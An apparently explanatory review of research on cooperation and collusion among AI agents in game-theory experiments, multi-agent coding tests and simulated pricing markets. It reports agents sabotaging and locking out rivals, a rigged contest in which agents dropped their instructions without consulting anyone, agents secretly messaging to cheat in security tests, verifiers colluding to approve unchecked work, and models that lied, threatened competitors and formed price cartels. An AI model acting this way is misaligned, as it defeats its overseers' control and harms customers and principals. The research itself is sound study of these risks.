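Agents that saw no history had nothing to reciprocate and often defected. Agents that saw the last two rounds could respond to a defection and then forget it. When agents saw the last 80 rounds, a defection and the retaliation that followed stayed visible for the next 80 rounds, while more defections accumulated. Forgetting thus had the same effect as deliberate forgiveness in generous tit for tat.

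To check whether the content of the record, rather than its length, caused the problem, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models. They also paired agents that saw 80 rounds with agents that saw two. The agents with the longer memory cooperated less than their partners, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout.

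Lessons drawn from earlier games can do similar damage. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four models play short dilemmas before a longer public goods game. After each stage, another model summarized the strategic lessons for the players to read. Players who went through the whole sequence earned 27% less in the final game than players with no preparation. When the summaries contained only bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, players earned more than the unprepared ones. The strategic lessons had taught players to expect betrayal, which made sense in a three-round game but not in a longer one where they could punish free-riders.

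### Does reasoning make agents free-ride?

Liu and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, cooperated less than other models. In their own experiments, cooperation usually declined less when the agents gave a decision without writing out their reasoning. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds visible cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. This gap overstates the typical effect because it comes from the game in which reasoning most reduced this model's cooperation.

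Other evidence shows reasoning models cooperating. GPT-5.2, for example, was a reliable partner in the games with people. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that models' choices in a repeated dilemma depended on their partner's reputation, past moves and displayed emotions. Some reasoning models cooperated even when they predicted that the partner would retaliate. One model's stated reasoning was that being exploited would only reduce its score for that round from 3 points to 2, and that it could defect in the next round if necessary.

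Reasoning therefore seems to have different effects in different games. In a one-off dilemma, working out the payoffs leads to defection, and the recent models in CoopEval defected there with or without reasoning. In a repeated game, a model can use its reasoning to list old betrayals or to weigh future gains. Liu and colleagues found more language about the long term in the settings where cooperation survived.

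They tested this explanation by training Mistral-7B, a small model, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it wasn't trained on. But 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning. Its partners were copies of itself, so the result doesn't show whether it would still punish a cheat.

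### Talking and punishing

To cooperate in the Stag Hunt, agents need only enough confidence that the others will hunt stag too, and a one-word message can give them that confidence. Madmoun and Lahlou had four different models play a four-player version. The models never cooperated without communication, but they cooperated 96.7% of the time when each could send one word first. Groups made up of two pairs from the same model families cooperated 52% of the time without communication and always cooperated with it. These are older models, but GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview showed the same pattern.

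Talk was less useful where agents gained by breaking their word. In the public goods game, four players contributed tokens to a pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally, so a player got back only 0.4 of each token it put in. Players could also spend tokens to punish each other. Communication raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128, because agents that said they were willing to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the pool was multiplied by 4, communication brought contributions to 100% and raised payoffs slightly. But each player then got back the full value of every token it put in, so it gained nothing by keeping its tokens.

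Punishment has also worked badly in other tests. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with data from people. When agents could pay to punish each other, they typically did so in 97% of runs, and contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishment. In theory, the threat of punishment sustains cooperation because agents rarely need to carry it out, but these models punished so often that punishment could hardly have worked as a threat.

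### Agents that act alike

Communication can even help agents defect together. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that could talk during a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which badly reduced their total reward. Anthropic attributes this to the agents' similarity. Agents built on the same model tend to act alike in the same situation, so when one makes a bad decision, the others tend to make it too. This similarity also makes it easy for agents to collude on prices.

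Anthropic saw a similar failure when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no way to coordinate, so each wrote software that contacted the system 30 times a second to get its own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Each agent had a reason to send requests more often if the others did, but this made the congestion worse. Anthropic suggests giving agents a shared forum where they could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and how readily the model collaborates.

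Even agents with a common goal can find it hard to work together. In another experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but made conflicting changes, and much of their work never became part of the game. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its work accepted, but its games were poor, as were all the others.

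### Incompatible instructions

Anthropic's most revealing test gave agents goals that could not all succeed. Three copies of the same model each had instructions to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours at a time, and sorted the outcomes into four groups:

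- truce, in which all three agents agreed on a resolution;
- force, in which one agent locked the others out;
- passivity, in which all but one agent gave up;
- no settlement.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and tried to protect and disguise their own. With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes still ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, while dozens of episodes with the two older models were unresolved after four hours.

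These conflicts began with private information, since no agent knew what the others had been told to do. Unlike the states in Fearon's theory, the agents had little reason to hide their instructions. Once they explained them to each other, some recognised that nobody was being hostile. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide.

Anthropic concludes that more capable models can use force sooner and are not necessarily better at coordinating. The Mythos models often locked out their rivals before looking for a better solution. In some episodes they won by force, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Reaching a truce late did little harm here because the agents could restore what they had taken, but it would help much less after irreparable damage.

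In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest software. An agent working in Rust planned to propose such a contest because Rust would probably win, and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. The agents had managed to choose among rules that each favoured somebody, but they left two of the three sets of instructions unfulfilled without consulting anyone.

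Agents may also cooperate when they are supposed to be working separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents in a security test found a way to exchange messages and worked together to cheat. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group, sometimes under pressure from other agents. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin suggests that they may have learned this from being trained to be agreeable, from human accounts of self-sacrifice or from training that rewards shared success.

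### When one bargainer is stronger

Agents that do reach a deal may divide the gains unequally. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each had $100 and a Claude agent to buy and sell personal belongings for them. The agents negotiated in ordinary language and could not consult the employees. In the version where the employees actually exchanged the goods afterward, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

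Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. Across all four versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

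People hardly noticed the difference between the models, rating Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its chance of selling or, after Anthropic controlled for asking prices, to the price it got.

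The inequality did not make cooperation unstable, because a weaker agent could refuse any offer and so could still gain from these deals. But if owners can't tell that they are getting a bad deal, they have no reason to demand better terms or a better agent. The traders were colleagues swapping things they could do without, and companies with more at stake might use a stronger agent's advantage more ruthlessly.

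### How much depends on the test?

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that trivial changes to the instructions can greatly change how often models cooperate. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. The instructions described each agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often when this description was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph.

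The choice of format shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms also raised cooperation. Changing the layout of the history of play mostly shifted cooperation by less than 10 points. This does not contradict the findings on memory, because Liu and colleagues changed how much history the agents saw and what it contained, not just its layout.

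A cooperation rate from a single prompt is weak evidence about a model, and results from one model are weak evidence about others. In a contribution game without communication, *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) measured cooperation rates of 100% for Claude, 64% for DeepSeek, 16% for Grok and 0% for Qwen. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which used 38 games, found that cooperation also varies between generations of models.

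Comparisons within one experiment, such as the same model with short and long histories, are more informative than overall rates if they hold up when the instructions are reworded. In the shared-danger game, most models' average payments barely changed across several versions of the instructions, but Qwen's dropout rate in the last round varied widely.

Results with people are also a poor guide to what groups of models will do. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Even with the model that came closest to the human average, the agents differed from each other much less than people do. On a regular grid, the spread in individual cooperation rates was 7 percentage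 points, compared with 17 among people. A population this uniform may lack the few stubborn reciprocators that can keep cooperation going when others give up, as the slow learners did in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations.

Models may also recognise famous games from their training data. The original instructions for the shared-danger game called it a collective-risk social dilemma. When Huynh and colleagues removed the name, most models still paid even when there was no risk, so the name alone did not cause this behaviour, though models could still have recognised the game from its rules. Anthropic's turf war experiment avoids much of this problem because it resembles ordinary programming work more than a textbook game. However, it covers only Claude models, and each agent faced copies of itself.

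Finally, almost nothing was at stake for the agents. Multiplying every payoff by the same number should make no difference to a player that maximises its expected score. Yet *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, found that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the size of the payoffs and on whether the instructions were in English or Vietnamese. Even the largest payoffs in that study were only points, which no agent could use to gain lasting power over its partner.

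## Does price collusion between AI agents last, and what would break it?

When AI agents set prices for firms, the stakes are money instead of game points, and their cooperation is easier to measure than any other kind. The gain from colluding is the profit above what competition would allow. Customers are harmed because they pay more or stop buying. Punishment can be observed when one agent cuts its price after a rival does.

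### The pricing game

Many researchers use the simulated market in Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and in every round both set a price at the same time. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of potential customers who buy from the first firm is

e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1),

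where the 1 stands for the option of buying from neither. These are the results for every 100 potential customers:

| | Price | Customers who buy | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete | 1.47 | 94 | 22.3 |
| Firms collude fully | 1.92 | 73 | 33.7 |

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the collusive price is what a monopolist owning both firms would charge. If a rival charges 1.92, a firm's most profitable undercut is to about 1.66, which earns it 41.2 for that round, compared with 33.7 per round under collusion and 22.3 under competition. The grim-trigger threshold is therefore (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.40.

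Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the profit under full collusion. Competition gives a gain of 0% and full collusion a gain of 100%.

### Algorithms that learn to punish

Calvano and colleagues let pairs of Q-learners set prices in this market with a δ of 0.95. Each algorithm could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. It therefore faced 225 situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price, and it had to try each combination many times. The algorithms could not send messages and had no instructions to collude.

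The pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied gained, on average, 70% to 90% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit, depending on how fast they learned and how long they kept trying random prices. At the settings studied most closely, they gained 85%, earning about 32 per 100 customers instead of the competitive 22.3.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its own price in the next round, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both then gradually raised their prices, usually returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. The algorithm that cut its price first was worse off in more than 95% of cases and lost 3–4% of its discounted profits on average.

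No pair of algorithms learned grim trigger, the strategy of punishing a price cut forever. The algorithms try random prices while they learn, so permanent punishment would have trapped them in a price war. Collusion also persisted with more than two firms, with average gains of 64% among three and 56% among four.

But the algorithms learned slowly. They took between 400,000 and several million rounds to settle, and about 850,000 at mid-range settings. If prices changed every hour, 850,000 rounds would take about 97 years, although profits started to rise well before the algorithms settled.

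The algorithms' collusion survived a price cut but weakened sharply when a partner was replaced. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

### Collusion or poor learning?

An algorithm may charge high prices without colluding, because it may not have learned that undercutting is profitable. In an older experiment that Calvano and colleagues discuss, Q-learners restricted output, which raised prices, even when they had no memory and so could not have punished anyone.

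Calvano and colleagues answer this objection by showing that their own algorithms compete when collusion is impossible. Without memory, the algorithms earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When δ was 0.35, just below the grim-trigger threshold, the gain was 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for up to 12 points of that.

The objection is stronger against algorithms that learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), Frick used a newer method, soft actor-critic, in the same market. Its neural networks learn about many prices from each observation, whereas a Q-learner updates one combination of prices at a time. Each of Frick's 100 simulations ran for 50,000 rounds, or about six years if prices were set hourly.

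The average profit gain was about 30%, which is modest, since by Frick's own benchmark, firms that picked prices at random would gain 40%. In 36% of the tests at the end, a firm that cut its price for one round gained nothing by it. That share had been 41% after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive and undercutting could gain little, so the 36% doesn't measure collusion by itself. Better evidence is that after the unprofitable cuts, the rival retaliated for about one round and both firms then gradually raised their prices again.

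When undercutting was profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent. In the one simulation that Frick maps in detail, the firms returned to their earlier prices after small cuts, but a large cut moved both to a second stable point near the competitive price.

Frick also mentions another algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, that reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever its rival did. Such prices hurt customers as much as real collusion does, but they are less likely to last because any rival that notices can undercut them without being punished. They can also disappear when algorithms learn better. Frick cites work by John Asker and colleagues in which algorithms used economic theory to estimate what every possible price would have earned, and prices typically fell to the competitive level.

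### Language models need far fewer rounds

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds of prices and its own sales, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or the fact that the rival was also an AI system.

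In 42 sessions, the agents generally ended up charging well above the competitive price. In half the sessions, the instructions stressed profit, and the agents earned close to the monopoly profit. In the other half, the instructions also said that a lower price usually sells more. This reduced prices and profits, though both stayed above the competitive level. When asked directly, the first group of agents also answered that lower prices sell more, so the added sentence worked by directing agents to information they already had.

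Fish and colleagues then tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They returned to an early round of a finished session, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let it choose its prices again. It set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to follow each other's price cuts and increases for several rounds, as they would if they were punishing cuts and rewarding increases. Fish and colleagues later found that their main results held with GPT-5.2.

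Poor learning is a less convincing explanation for high prices here. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents based on DeepSeek-R1 priced almost exactly at the competitive level when told to consider only immediate profit. When told to consider the long run, two copies of the same model charged 22% more.

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game in which all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without direct messages, the agents used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

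Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than the agreed minimum prices, because competing sellers of the same product also tend to charge the same price. Anthropic treats the matching as collusion but does not report how high the prices were.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations used it from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that choose to adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters to estimate the software's effect.

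In an early version of the study, Assad found that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where stations had local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did.

This pattern points to weaker competition. If the software had only predicted demand better, a station with no local competitor should have gained too. Unequal pricing speed can also raise prices without collusion, but it should matter most when only one station has the software, so it doesn't fit the pattern well either. But nobody outside the firms could inspect the algorithms, so the study can't show whether the algorithms punished price cuts.

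Frick notes that the margins took a couple of years to rise, about as long as human sellers took to coordinate in another petrol market. Prices changed about once an hour, so two years is roughly 17,500 rounds. That is far fewer than Q-learners need and about a third of the length of Frick's simulations. The stations' software may have learned from past data or in simulations first, or it may work quite differently from the algorithms researchers have tested.

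*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared the prices that people and trained Q-learners set in the same simple laboratory market. With two firms, prices were higher when algorithms ran both than when people did, while a person facing an algorithm charged about as much as people did when facing each other. With three firms, replacing one person with an algorithm made the market more competitive, but adding more algorithms could raise prices again.

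### What outlasts the reward or the partner

An operator that discovers collusion might remove the incentive for it or replace one of the agents. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested both remedies on language models, though not in a market. Two agents repeatedly checked each other's work on code. A rule allowed an agent to approve the other's work only after reading a complete log of it, but the logs ran to thousands of characters and each message could hold only 200, so the agents could follow the rule only by rejecting everything. But they earned 10 points for each correct verdict, and because the work was usually sound, they earned more points by approving it.

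New agents rejected each other's work. With the reward, many pairs eventually began to approve it without the log, and Cahyono counted this as collusion. He saved 15 such pairs for each of three models and resumed each pair under different conditions. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents approved:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
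| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty with a warning that names the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Once the reward had stopped, approving neither earned nor lost the agents any points, so these pairs may have been following a habit instead of resisting a temptation. The penalty was a harder test because it took away 10 points for each approval without the log, which cancelled the reward for a correct one. When Cahyono imposed it without an explanation, pairs still colluded in 66%, 100% and 98% of rounds.

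Replacing one agent stopped joint approval if the reward had also stopped, but the remaining agent still approved unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the new agent learned to approve it too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the new agent was a different model.

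Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion with all three models, but deleting only part of the record often did not. Deleting past messages ended collusion between GPT-6-Luna agents, reduced it to 45% with Gemini and made no difference with DeepSeek, whose agents could rely on other parts of their record.

The agents had learned to ignore an impossible rule, which is a mild form of collusion. Cahyono also removed the cause by letting complete logs through, and made one agent's work faulty. The former colluders approved the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they had not become willing to cover up for each other.

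Cahyono tried the same test in a simulated market, but new GPT-6-Luna agents did not start out pricing competitively, so he could not distinguish lasting collusion from new agents' usual behavior. This is worse for an operator than lasting collusion, because replacing a pricing agent achieves little if its successor charges high prices from the start.

### Breaking collusion without breaking cooperation

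Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers in their market to see what would bring prices down. The sellers were language models unless the table says otherwise:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
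| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Competition authorities could therefore try to keep many sellers in the market, keep their software varied, and limit what they know about each other. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not help, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. Having more sellers is not always enough either. Prices were highest with three sellers, and Anthropic's groups of up to eight found ways to coordinate.

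These measures work by removing the conditions that any cooperation needs. Agents that share a computer network also keep to their fair shares only if they are patient and can see what the others are doing. Letting agents read each other's code helps them cooperate for good or bad purposes. A general rule that kept agents ignorant of each other would prevent some cartels, but also harmless agreements.

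Wiping agents' memories has a similar drawback, because the agents lose their record of who kept past agreements. It may also have to be repeated. When Cahyono wiped both agents' memories but left the reward in place, all 15 DeepSeek pairs were colluding again within five rounds.

Banning private messages would stop agents from agreeing on minimum prices in words, but Anthropic's agents still matched prices without private messages. The ban would also remove the easiest way to build trust in a Stag Hunt. Instructions not to collude are more selective, and Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to them. However, Cahyono cites an experiment in another simulated market where such instructions were unreliable and an enforced rule worked. Fish and colleagues' results suggest that regulating instructions would be difficult, since a harmless-looking sentence about profit was enough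 to raise prices.

Rules about prices can backfire too. In April 2026, Germany changed how petrol stations may set prices. According to DICE, an economics institute in Düsseldorf, stations went from seven or eight price spikes a day to a single predictable rise at midday. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) estimates that petrol margins rose by 5–6 cents a litre in the weeks after the change, with the strongest effect at the start, while diesel margins did not change significantly. The study does not separate stations that use pricing algorithms from those that don't.

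Authorities could be more precise by testing the software itself. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing algorithm and run it in a simulation of its market. They could then force a price cut and see whether the algorithm retaliates. This test would not interfere with other forms of cooperation, but it would miss algorithms that charge high prices whatever their rivals do. A capable language model might also recognise the test and behave differently, so authorities would have to watch actual prices as well.

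Developers face the same conflict when they train agents. In 2026, agents from more than one company coordinated without permission during security tests. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that training agents to work in teams may make them adopt a group's goals too readily, while training them to compete may teach them to deceive and exploit each other. Anthropic trained some Claude models to run businesses and to withstand hostile agents. In a test where AI agents run rival businesses, these models lied, threatened competitors and formed cartels. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.
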